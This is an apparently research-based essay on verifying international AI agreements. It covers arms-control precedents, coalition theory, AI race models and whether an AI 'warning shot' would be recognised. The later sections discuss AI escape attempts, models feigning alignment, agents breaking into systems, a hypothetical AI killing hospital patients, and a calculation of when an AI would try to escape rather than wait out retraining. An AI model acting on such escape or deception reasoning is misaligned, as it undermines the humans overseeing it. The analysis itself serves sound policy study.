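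Keeping the treaty is worth 10 points to Southland, and attacking Northland without inside knowledge would be worth 2. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 1 point to the value of an attack if Northland keeps its other military secrets outside the buildings that inspectors visit, and 3 points if it keeps them inside.

| Situation | Detection needed | Value of attacking at that level of access | Value of keeping the treaty | Is a deal possible? |
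|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other secrets are elsewhere | 60% | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Other secrets are in the same buildings | 60% | 14 | 10 | No |
| Same buildings, but a sensor halves what inspectors learn | 60% | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Same buildings, after a near-miss makes the treaty worth more to Southland | 60% | 14 | 15 | Yes |
| As above, but the near-miss also raises the prize for cheating from 30 to 80 | 80% | 20 | 15 | No |

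The scanner at Votkinsk did the job of the sensor in the third row. The last two rows show how a near-miss could help or hinder inspections. If the near-miss makes countries value the agreement more, they may accept access they had thought too dangerous. But if it also shows how powerful the weapon is, as Hiroshima did, they have more reason to cheat and need stricter inspections, which are harder to accept.

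### How good is the evidence for the trade-off?

Coe and Vaynman test the idea in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian aircraft factories and trained men could quickly be put to military use. Inspectors could have checked compliance, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain objected. Its naval leaders feared that inspections would show how small its stocks of war material had become, and ministers worried that France would then stop trusting British promises of protection.

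In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear forces, but they reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had improved enough for each side to check on the other from above.

Iraq refused inspectors access to some sites even though it had no banned weapons left to hide. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the security service that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service protected him. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American leaders took his refusals as proof that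 he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened everything to inspectors and the war would not have happened. This conclusion is less certain than their account of why Iraq refused, since it assumes that Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of his weapons and would have left him alone once inspectors had proved there were none.

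The severity of the trade-off is also hard to measure. Soviet missile factories held many of the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, yet Soviet leaders had come to think inspections fairly safe. The inspection procedures had improved, but so had relations with Washington. If the severity depends on what officials believed at the time, it is easy to conclude that the trade-off was severe whenever talks failed. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this by naming features that can be checked in advance, such as whether the weapon is large and whether other secrets are nearby. They also point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

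They suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a country was complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, so the CIA's use of it will make the next promise of neutrality harder to believe.

### What would an inspector of AI need to see?

AI would test both requirements. The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their plan would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit.

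Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking AI chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored building. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used in training. At half that speed, a cluster of 16 would take about four years to reach the upper limit, but only two weeks to reach the lower one. A hundred such clusters in different places could reach the upper limit in two weeks if they worked together without losing speed. They would lose some speed, but inspectors would still need to do more than count chips in large buildings to detect this kind of training.

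| What inspectors check | What it can show | What else it may reveal | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Whether a country could carry out a large training run | Its total computing power, and where to attack it | Track sales from the factory and count chips without examining their work |
| Power use | Whether a building may hold many chips | How busy the site is | Measure from outside the building |
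| Training runs | How much computation a developer used, and whether it was training a model or running one | Training methods, data and military customers | Devices that report only the type and amount of computation |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Whether a model is the one that the developer declared | The model itself, which a thief could copy and run | Compare a digital fingerprint of the file without reading it |

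Counting chips is the step governments could take soonest with little exposure. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and compulsory reports with power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. They want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish training from ordinary use, but these still need developing. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The mechanisms would have to do what the scanner did at Votkinsk, but on a device that the suspected cheat owns and can take apart.

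Even disclosing where data centres are might be dangerous. Hatz reviews a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack vital AI infrastructure. If governments took that threat seriously, rivals could use a list of chip locations to choose targets. Hatz also discusses Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

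Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each gather its own evidence, which should make the findings more convincing to both but would give up the protection a neutral inspector might provide. A joint inspectorate with sealed instruments would be safer, but each government would need to believe that the other had not tampered with the instruments or recruited the staff as spies.

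A building used for AI, like an aircraft factory in the 1930s, can serve both civilian customers and the armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic option for the interwar powers, banning all motor vehicles so that nobody would need to tell civilian ones from military ones. The 16-chip rule is a milder version that makes cheating easier to spot by restricting harmless users too, and the resulting loss grows as their uses become more valuable.

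Limits on chips would also weaken as researchers found ways to train better models with less computation, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research too. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors can watch the few large plants that make nuclear bomb material, but turning the material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases. An AI researcher testing an idea on a handful of chips would be even harder to find. To enforce a ban on that kind of work, inspectors would have to watch laboratories, companies and individual researchers, which is step 6 on the scale.

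No regime has reached step 6 worldwide. Inspectors were at Votkinsk day and night, but they watched the exits of one plant and could not go inside. In Iraq, the UN demanded access to the whole country, and got as far as it did only because Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions.

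## Could rivals agree to monitoring without a dominant power?

No coalition could defeat the United States or China, as one defeated Iraq, without risking nuclear war, so both would have to agree to any monitoring that covered them. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether states can agree on demanding rules when none of them is strong enough to lead, but mostly in the context of trade and money. When a country cheats on a tariff agreement, it does some economic harm and the others have time to respond. They may not have time if a country hides a dangerous laboratory.

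### Does order need a leader?

The economist Charles Kindleberger started the argument with *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the slump of the 1930s. He blamed its depth and length on the lack of a country willing and able to keep the world economy going. Before the First World War, Britain had bought other countries' goods in bad times and lent when other lenders stopped. By the 1930s Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States was unwilling to, though it had the money. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs exactly one country to act as its stabiliser.

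Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes it as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. On this view, open trade is what economists call a public good, like clean air, because countries benefit whether or not they contribute. Each country would therefore like the others to bear the cost, but a very large one may get so much of the benefit that it gains even if it pays the whole cost.

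In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) distinguished a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader provides order and smaller countries benefit, from a coercive version, in which the leader makes the others contribute. Baruch's plan for atomic energy had elements of both.

The best-known reply is Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane accepted that the United States had built the main economic regimes after 1945 and that a hegemon often plays a large part in creating them, but he denied that they had to collapse as American power declined. In his account, governments cooperate by adjusting conflicting policies to suit one another. They would have nothing to negotiate if their policies already suited everyone, so rivalry does not prove that cooperation is impossible.

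Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, which helps explain why the IAEA has outlasted the Cold War. This is less encouraging for AI, which has no inspectorate to maintain. Keohane did think that states with important enough shared interests could create regimes without a hegemon, but he did not claim that this was easy or that the economic regimes of his day had come about this way. He still thought cooperation without a hegemon was possible when he looked back in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016).

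Rivals also cannot rely on the rise of a new hegemon. Keohane noted that hegemons have usually emerged from major wars, as Britain did in 1815 and the United States in 1945, and he assumed that another world war would be too destructive to leave any country in that position.

Some critics went further than Keohane and argued that a hegemon might harm open trade. Gowa (2011, first published in 1989) argues in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that they overstated their case. The theory's assumptions may be unrealistic, but they capture real obstacles, including that each state's best policy depends on what it expects the others to do. That obstacle is at least as serious for agreements about weapons.

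### How many countries are enough?

Snidal objected that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. Without that assumption, a few middle-sized states may be able to do what one large state did. They need to form a critical group, the smallest set of states that benefits from cooperating even if every other state free-rides.

Suppose that any country that accepts inspectors loses 6 points, in money and exposed secrets. Each country that accepts them makes every country safer, and the benefit is larger if that country does a lot of dangerous work. The members of a group all gain if the benefits each receives from the whole group's acceptance add up to more than 6 points.

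| Who does the dangerous work | Benefit to every country from each member | Smallest group that gains | Gain per member | Gain to a country that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one country | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Mostly two countries | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Many countries, in similar amounts | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

A country that did most of the dangerous work would open its laboratories even if nobody followed, as a benevolent hegemon would. If the work were spread over many countries, none would act alone, but four could act together. Cooperation is still possible without a hegemon, but it is more complicated because four countries have six relationships to manage, while two have only one.

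Staying out brings a larger gain than joining, however. If one of the four leaves, the other three gain nothing overall and will probably give up as well, so each has a reason to stay. A fifth member would gain 4 points by staying but 8 by leaving if the other four carried on, so the group tends to stay small. It also depends on members noticing when one of them leaves. A new tariff is public, but a laboratory can be kept secret, so a critical group for dangerous technology needs monitoring just to hold together.

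Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, gave some support to Snidal's conclusion that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but found his argument for it weak and offered a different model.

The members of a critical group also need a way to bind themselves. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, which concerns the G7 rich democracies, proposes that several great powers can act together as a "group hegemon", but only with an institution that shapes how they behave. Without one, they face the old problems of distrust, poor information and broken promises.

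The G7 is the wrong group for AI because it leaves out China, one of the two leading developers. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, while a hundred countries had joined none. He adds that private companies decide much of what gets built and when. A government that joined a critical group would therefore have to control its own companies for its promise to mean much.

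### Who led the regimes with inspectors?

The United States led alone after some shocks and shared the lead with the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis. The IAEA led after Chernobyl, and the WHO led after SARS. So states have reached agreements without a dominant power, but in those two cases they at first agreed to little more than a duty to notify.

No regime in the previous section reached step 4 or 5 against the wishes of the strongest states. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty on intermediate-range missiles themselves. In 1990, before governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, they also agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The permanent members of the Security Council allowed the inspections in Iraq, and the countries with nuclear weapons decided which of the IAEA's stricter inspection rules would apply to them.

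Refusal by a single great power has stopped several other schemes. The Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan, and the United States blocked the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it, including the United States and China, which have not. The consent of great powers therefore looks necessary, at least for a technology in which they are ahead. These cases don't prove that great powers also have to lead, since the schemes they backed might have succeeded anyway.

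Argentina and Brazil come closer to being rivals who agreed to inspections on their own. Both had built plants outside international inspection that could have produced material for bombs. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. No superpower ran it and no near-miss preceded it. Both countries had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and their presidents had already toured each other's nuclear plants. The case shows that two rivals can form a critical group. Their agreement was easier to reach than one on AI would be, because neither country had a bomb to give up or a lead to protect, and the great powers had no reason to object.

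### One unmonitored laboratory

A critical group works well for a problem like carbon emissions, because if the countries responsible for 80 per cent of emissions stop emitting, 80 per cent of the problem goes away. A dyke is different because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are, which economists call a weakest-link problem. Offence dominance makes dangerous technology more like the dyke, since a single laboratory could release a pathogen that other countries could not defend against in time.

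How closely a technology resembles a dyke depends on how dangerous each unmonitored country is. Suppose that each of ten countries independently has the same chance of causing a global disaster in a decade, and that inspectors eliminate the danger wherever they go.

| Chance of causing a disaster, per unmonitored country | Total risk with no monitoring | Total risk with eight of ten monitored |
|---|---|---|
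| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% |

If each of ten countries poses only a small risk, monitoring eight of them removes most of the total risk, much as with emissions, but if each poses a large risk, the two left unmonitored are almost as dangerous as all ten. The risk also accumulates over time, so 19 per cent per decade comes to about 65 per cent over fifty years. If the dangerous work moves to the two countries without inspectors, the monitoring may achieve nothing.

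Differences in judgement create a similar problem, even among people who want to be careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI development may be subject to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If twenty developers each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a system to be safe, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one released it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people. Several of the projects' leaders dismissed safety concerns.

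A true weakest-link problem does at least remove the temptation to free-ride. Suppose ten countries would each gain 20 points from inspections and give up 6 to take part, but the inspections would work only if all ten joined. Once nine had joined, the tenth would gain a net 14 points by joining and nothing by staying out. But it could also demand something in return for joining, because the other nine would together be 126 points better off if it did.

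Paying a government to join helps only if the government can control its own territory. Some governments cannot, and some may not care about the disaster. The critical group would have to help the first kind with policing and would need some way to pressure the second.

### Could chips or trade bring in the outsiders?

Everyone benefits when a laboratory becomes safer, so a critical group can't withhold that safety from a country that refuses inspectors. It has to offer something it can withhold, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade in the chemicals it controlled. Keohane cites studies of crises, along with experiments and simulations, in which mixing threats and punishments with rewards often produced more cooperation than persuasion and good example alone.

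Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold for AI. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company supplies machines that the most advanced factories need. A few governments could therefore supply chips only to countries that accept inspectors. In the example with four members, joining would leave a fifth country 4 points worse off, so it would gain from joining if access to chips were worth more than 4 points to it.

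The suppliers would have to be willing to lose sales, though. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to race, but it also suggests that commercial interests can weaken restrictions on chips. And because the controls have so far served to keep China behind, Beijing might see a chip regime as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to make an American lead permanent.

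Control over chips would probably weaken with time as well. China is trying to make its own, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build AI far beyond human ability on widely accessible hardware. Control over equipment gives almost no leverage over pathogen work, since the equipment is common and many countries make it.

Trade penalties would affect more countries than chip controls, because every country trades. They would work best on small and medium-sized countries that depend on the American or Chinese market, and only if the United States and China both applied them. Neither chip controls nor trade penalties could force the United States or China to join, since each is large enough to absorb a penalty and to retaliate. If the two reached an agreement by other means, they could use these tools to extend it to other countries.

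### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

One model of the race gives reason to doubt that a near-miss would bring the two together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* imagines two countries that could each deploy AGI. Whoever goes first wins a prize, V, if the system turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Deploying costs I, and the country that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

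- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. If the winner takes everything, so that S is zero, going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, the chance of safety is 60 per cent, deploying costs 1 and the winner takes all.

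| Cost of disaster to each country | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| 20 | −3 | −8 | 5 |
| 100 | −35 | −40 | 5 |

When a disaster would mean a loss of 20, a country expects to lose 3 by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 8 if its rival deploys first. Such cases make up the model's "suicide region", which here covers any prize worth between about 1.7 and 15. If the disaster loss were 100, the region would run from 1.7 to about 68. A worse disaster raises only the top of the region, so countries race against their own interest in more situations.

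Under nuclear deterrence in the model, a country that refrains from a first strike expects to survive, because its rival is deterred too. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to wait. A country that waits in the AI race gets no such protection, because it suffers equally if its rival deploys an unsafe system.

Suppose an AI accident convinces both governments that the harm from a disaster would be 20 instead of 10. The advantage of going first is still 5, so the accident doesn't reduce the incentive to race. It could even speed up the race if each country thinks itself the more careful one. If a country puts its own chance of deploying safely at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, the advantage of going first is 6 when the harm is 10 and 7 when it is 20. This extra incentive, called the "saviour premium" in the model, grows with the size of the disaster, so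 the government that most fears a disaster may race the fastest.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The cancellation holds only if the rival is going to deploy anyway. In the model, a country can only deploy first or second, so the two sides cannot both hold back. This assumption may be realistic late in a race, when each side believes the other is weeks from finishing, but it is less realistic earlier, when governments would negotiate.

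The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that leads in AI do not last. If the loser soon catches up, coming second is less frightening, so there is less pressure to go first. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, even a lead of a few weeks might be enough for the winner to take nearly everything.

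The model is weaker in treating an accident only as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, because accidents are also evidence of how likely one is. If an accident cut both countries' estimate of the chance of safety from 60 to 30 per cent, the advantage of going first would fall from 5 to 2, and at 10 per cent the advantage would disappear.

Each government would have to apply the lesson to itself, though. If the accident happened in a rival's laboratory, a government might lower its estimate for the rival to 30 per cent but keep its own at 60. If a disaster counts as a loss of 20, the advantage of going first would then rise from 5 to 11. The same accident could slow the race if governments blamed the technology, or speed it up if they blamed the people using it.

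The number of countries matters less. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the disaster also cancels out with more than two countries. The model does not settle what happens if some countries have more to lose than others.

### What if both countries could hold back?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a more hopeful result in 2025. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* summarises their model as showing that a stable agreement to develop AGI safely becomes possible once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models differ mostly in timing, since the countries in the RAND model choose whether to race before the race has begun.

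With the numbers above, the two results are consistent if both countries can also hold back, which is worth zero to each, and if each has an even chance of finishing first when both race.

| What happens | Payoff if disaster costs 10 | Payoff if disaster costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys and its rival holds back | 1 | −3 |
| It holds back and its rival deploys | −4 | −8 |
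| Both race | −1.5 | −5.5 |

When a disaster means a loss of 10 points, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not last. When the loss is 20 points, a country that broke the promise would end up 3 points worse off, so it would prefer to keep it as long as its rival did too, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the loss from a disaster exceeds 12.5 points.

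A warning shot could therefore make a mutual halt worth keeping, but it would not create the trust that the halt needs. If the loss from a disaster is set at 20, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 45 per cent chance that its rival will. If the loss is set at 100, a 7 per cent chance is enough. Monitoring gives each government better grounds for estimating that chance, and it can be less reliable when the danger is greater.

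Rendall and colleagues are hopeful because they think the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, since an AI that escaped human control would threaten the winner and everyone else. They also doubt that a race is fully under way. They think China is not obviously trying to win one, and that the belief that it is comes largely from American companies and officials. If they are right, a government need not assume that its rival will deploy AI whatever happens. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans act on the belief that it already is racing.

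A shared threat helps only if leaders fear it more than they fear losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Suppose, in the example, that a government thought a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster, a loss of 20 points. It would then need to be 74 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 45 per cent. Leaders who saw defeat that way would need much more intrusive inspections than leaders who expected to live tolerably under a rival's lead.

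Inspections might also become destabilising near the end of a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reliable monitoring calms both sides while the technology is years away, because a country that can see its rival is far behind has time to work on safety. But if inspectors reported that the rival was about to finish, the country behind might rush out an unsafe system. The proposed remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. In the example above, the loser would need about 42 per cent to remove the advantage of going first. But once the winner became the most powerful country in the world, nobody could force it to keep that promise.

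Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could verify a halt or whether states would accept the monitoring it required. They have more hope for joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if other agreements failed. Such research would raise the chance that the first system was safe, whichever country built it, and neither government would have to admit inspectors.

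## Would an AI near-catastrophe be recognised, and would it come in time?

An AI accident can slow a race only if governments notice it, agree that AI was to blame and still have time to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* breaks this down into eight criteria:

1. **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know now.
2. **Timely:** it happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
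3. **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
4. **Sudden:** people feel its effects within a short period, so that everyone reacts at about the same time.
5. **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what people already thought plausible. Otherwise they learn nothing from it, or put it down to bad luck.
6. **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, and this is hard to deny.
7. **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development, instead of making them want more.
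8. **Ready response:** a worked-out policy already exists and has well-placed advocates.

Much of this restates Birkland's focusing events and Kingdon's policy windows. The main additions are timeliness and backlash, which both matter more for AI than for oil spills because an AI near-catastrophe may make some people want the capability that caused it.

The fifth criterion is open to dispute. Kingdon found that a disaster has more effect when it confirms what people already suspected, and *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* takes a similar view. Its author left a job in another field after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, and attributes that decision to years of earlier thinking about whether machines could master language. Someone without that background might have been surprised and then forgotten it. The criterion is compatible with this view if an event surprises ministers and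 voters while a few specialists, who had expected something like it, explain what it means.

### How three kinds of event measure up

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* grades several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on the first seven criteria. It omits the eighth because that criterion depends little on which event occurs. The table below puts the paper's reasoning into words.

| Criterion | AI-aided pandemic | Military uses of AI | AI-aided attack on infrastructure |
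|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible: AI widens the group of people who could try | Already under way | Plausible: such attacks happened even before capable AI agents |
| Timely | Doubtful: it could overwhelm governments while AI development continues | Plausible: better drone software may come early | Plausible |
| Visceral | Strong | Strong for armed robots, weak for secret command systems | Strong if it disrupts daily life |
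| Sudden | Strong | Weak: armies adopt AI by degrees | Doubtful: attacks may worsen by degrees |
| Unexpected | Strong | Doubtful: it may look like normal progress | Weak unless the damage or the AI's part in it is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | Weak | Doubtful: people may blame the robots' makers or the police | Fairly strong |
| Backlash | Weak | Weak | Doubtful |

None of the three is a good candidate for causing a backlash against AI. In a pandemic, governments would probably want AI to help with the response. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent, which gives other armies a reason to want them. After an attack on infrastructure, AI companies could argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Hiroshima similarly showed governments that the atomic bomb was worth having.

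A worse event would not necessarily be a better warning. A severe pandemic would make a deeper impression, but it might keep governments too busy to regulate AI while companies went on developing it.

A technically sophisticated attack is not guaranteed attention. In 2015 a cyberattack cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States.

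The judgement on infrastructure and attribution looks too generous. It rests on two claims: that capable AI has spread so widely that the next attackers will almost certainly use it, and that investigators can find traces, as they did when hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies and the code changed too fast for a human to be writing it. But if nearly every attacker uses AI, its involvement will seem ordinary, and officials will want to know who the attackers were and why the defences failed. Traces may also be inconclusive. According to the same analysis, nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part in the July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota.

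A fairer grade for attacks that people carry out with AI's help would be "uncertain". An AI that acted without instructions would be easier to blame, as in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

### Why AI leaves a weaker trail than fallout

After Chernobyl, Swedish scientists could measure the fallout that landed in Sweden, so the country did not have to rely on the Soviet Union's account of what had happened. The mixture of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind showed roughly where the fallout had come from.

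An AI incident leaves much of its evidence on computers that belong to the suspects. Investigators would have several questions to answer:

- **Was AI involved?** A pathogen need not carry any sign that its maker had help from AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, without that added complication.
- **Which system was it?** A company that runs a model for its customers may have records of what they asked it, but only if it kept them, and it may prefer not to hand them over. If someone downloaded a model and ran it privately, no company has any records.
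- **Was anyone directing it?** The same damage could come from an accident, a criminal or a foreign government.
- **Why did it behave that way?** Without an answer, nobody can say which rule would prevent a repeat.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI disaster whose cause takes a long time to identify. An AI that controls life-support machines in many hospitals deliberately lets several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while the relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has lost interest and some people refuse to believe the explanation.

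The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book that opposes building AI far more capable than people. Its article *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesign the cabin. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The comparison is a little harsh, since researchers can study a model's internal activity and written reasoning, but they can't yet explain a failure as completely as NASA could.

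*Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts an event as attributed if people believe that AI caused it, even if they are wrong. Such a belief may be enough to move voters in one country. An agreement between rival countries needs more, because most of the evidence would come from a company in one of them, and the other's government would suspect that somebody had edited it. To check, that government would need access to the company's records, which is the kind of access a treaty would be meant to create.

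The inquiry into COVID-19 stalled at the same point. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even the possibility of a laboratory leak should have been enough to stop the riskiest research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In August 2025, such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions.

### How people get used to warnings

People may also ignore an event because they have recently seen something almost as bad. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. An AI's first clumsy attempt to escape from a test makes the news. A better attempt gets less coverage, and by the time one succeeds, people no longer treat it as news.

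Harm could grow gradually without anyone reacting. Suppose people react only to an event at least three times as bad as the worst they remember. If each event is twice as bad as the one before, the harm will be 1,024 times greater after ten steps, and nobody will have reacted. A single eightfold jump would have alarmed them immediately. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes something similar in the use of robots against people. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused local outrage but no lasting response, and newspapers now treat robot assaults in Ukraine as news about the defence industry.

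Kingdon noticed that repetition can also build concern, and *Warning shots* reports that worry about AI has spread very fast since the start of 2026, although this is its author's impression, not a survey result. Experiments by Tinsley and her colleagues suggest that a series of escapes should make people more careful if they describe the escapes as near-disasters, and less careful if they describe them as tests that went fine.

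A fixed scale would make it harder for standards to slip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a framework with five severity levels, which is meant to help policy-makers recognise when to pause and intervene before a loss of control over AI gets worse. A level-four event would be rated level four even if everybody had got used to level three, but governments would still have to decide what to do about it.

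Some people might not change their minds even after great harm. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe for humanity at 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise that estimate only to 0.25 per cent after a series of worsening AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. But they were predicting their own reactions to hypothetical disasters, which people often do badly. A government could also want inspections after 100,000 deaths without fearing human extinction.

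### Would a dangerous system show itself early?

There may be no useful warning. If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that gives people a chance to stop it. An AI a tenth of the way to that ability would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and they might draw lessons only about weak systems. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, companies could blame the terrorist.

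This argument assumes that a dangerous AI would lose little by waiting. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of escaping human control if it tries now and a 50 per cent chance if it tries in a year, and that people would shut it down after a failed attempt. If it could be sure of lasting the year with its aims unchanged, it would do much better to wait. But if its developer is likely to retrain or replace it, so that it has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting the year unchanged, waiting gives it a 2.5 per cent chance of escaping and it does better to try now. Waiting is the better choice only if its chance of lasting the year unchanged is above 10 per cent.

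*Preparing for a warning shot* gives four reasons to expect partial failures before a catastrophe. One is that AI models are replaced frequently. Another is that their abilities are uneven, so a system that excels at some tasks may misjudge an obstacle and fail visibly. Progress may also slow or stall, which would leave more time between the first worrying systems and the most dangerous ones. Finally, small warnings have already appeared, including models that pretended to share their developers' aims, and these have influenced public debate. The essay argues that the chance of a high-profile warning is too large to ignore, but not that one is likely. It also concedes that a model might wait if it expected to pass its aims on to its successors.

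Having many AI systems also makes a failed attempt more likely to come before a successful one, because the first system to try would tend to be the one that most overestimated its chances. If many systems made independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the first ten would all fail. Copies of one model would not be independent, though, since they would tend to reach the same decision at the same time. Somebody would also have to detect the failures and make them public, and people might stop worrying after ten harmless ones.

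*Warning shots* suggests that governments may not need a warning. It points out that they understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off, and that AI threatens politicians' own lives. Governments did start building the bomb before seeing one explode, but the United States offered international control only ten months after Hiroshima. The example therefore shows that an argument can persuade governments to pursue a weapon, but not that it can persuade them to give one up.

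### Would the means already have spread?

When attacking is easier than defending, a warning may come after the dangerous tools have reached many people. As AI systems that can help with weapons become cheaper, more people acquire them without anyone deciding to spread them, which *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls "proliferation by default". After Hiroshima there was still time to limit who had the bomb, because only states could build one. If a small group uses AI in an attack, that is evidence that small groups already have the tools.

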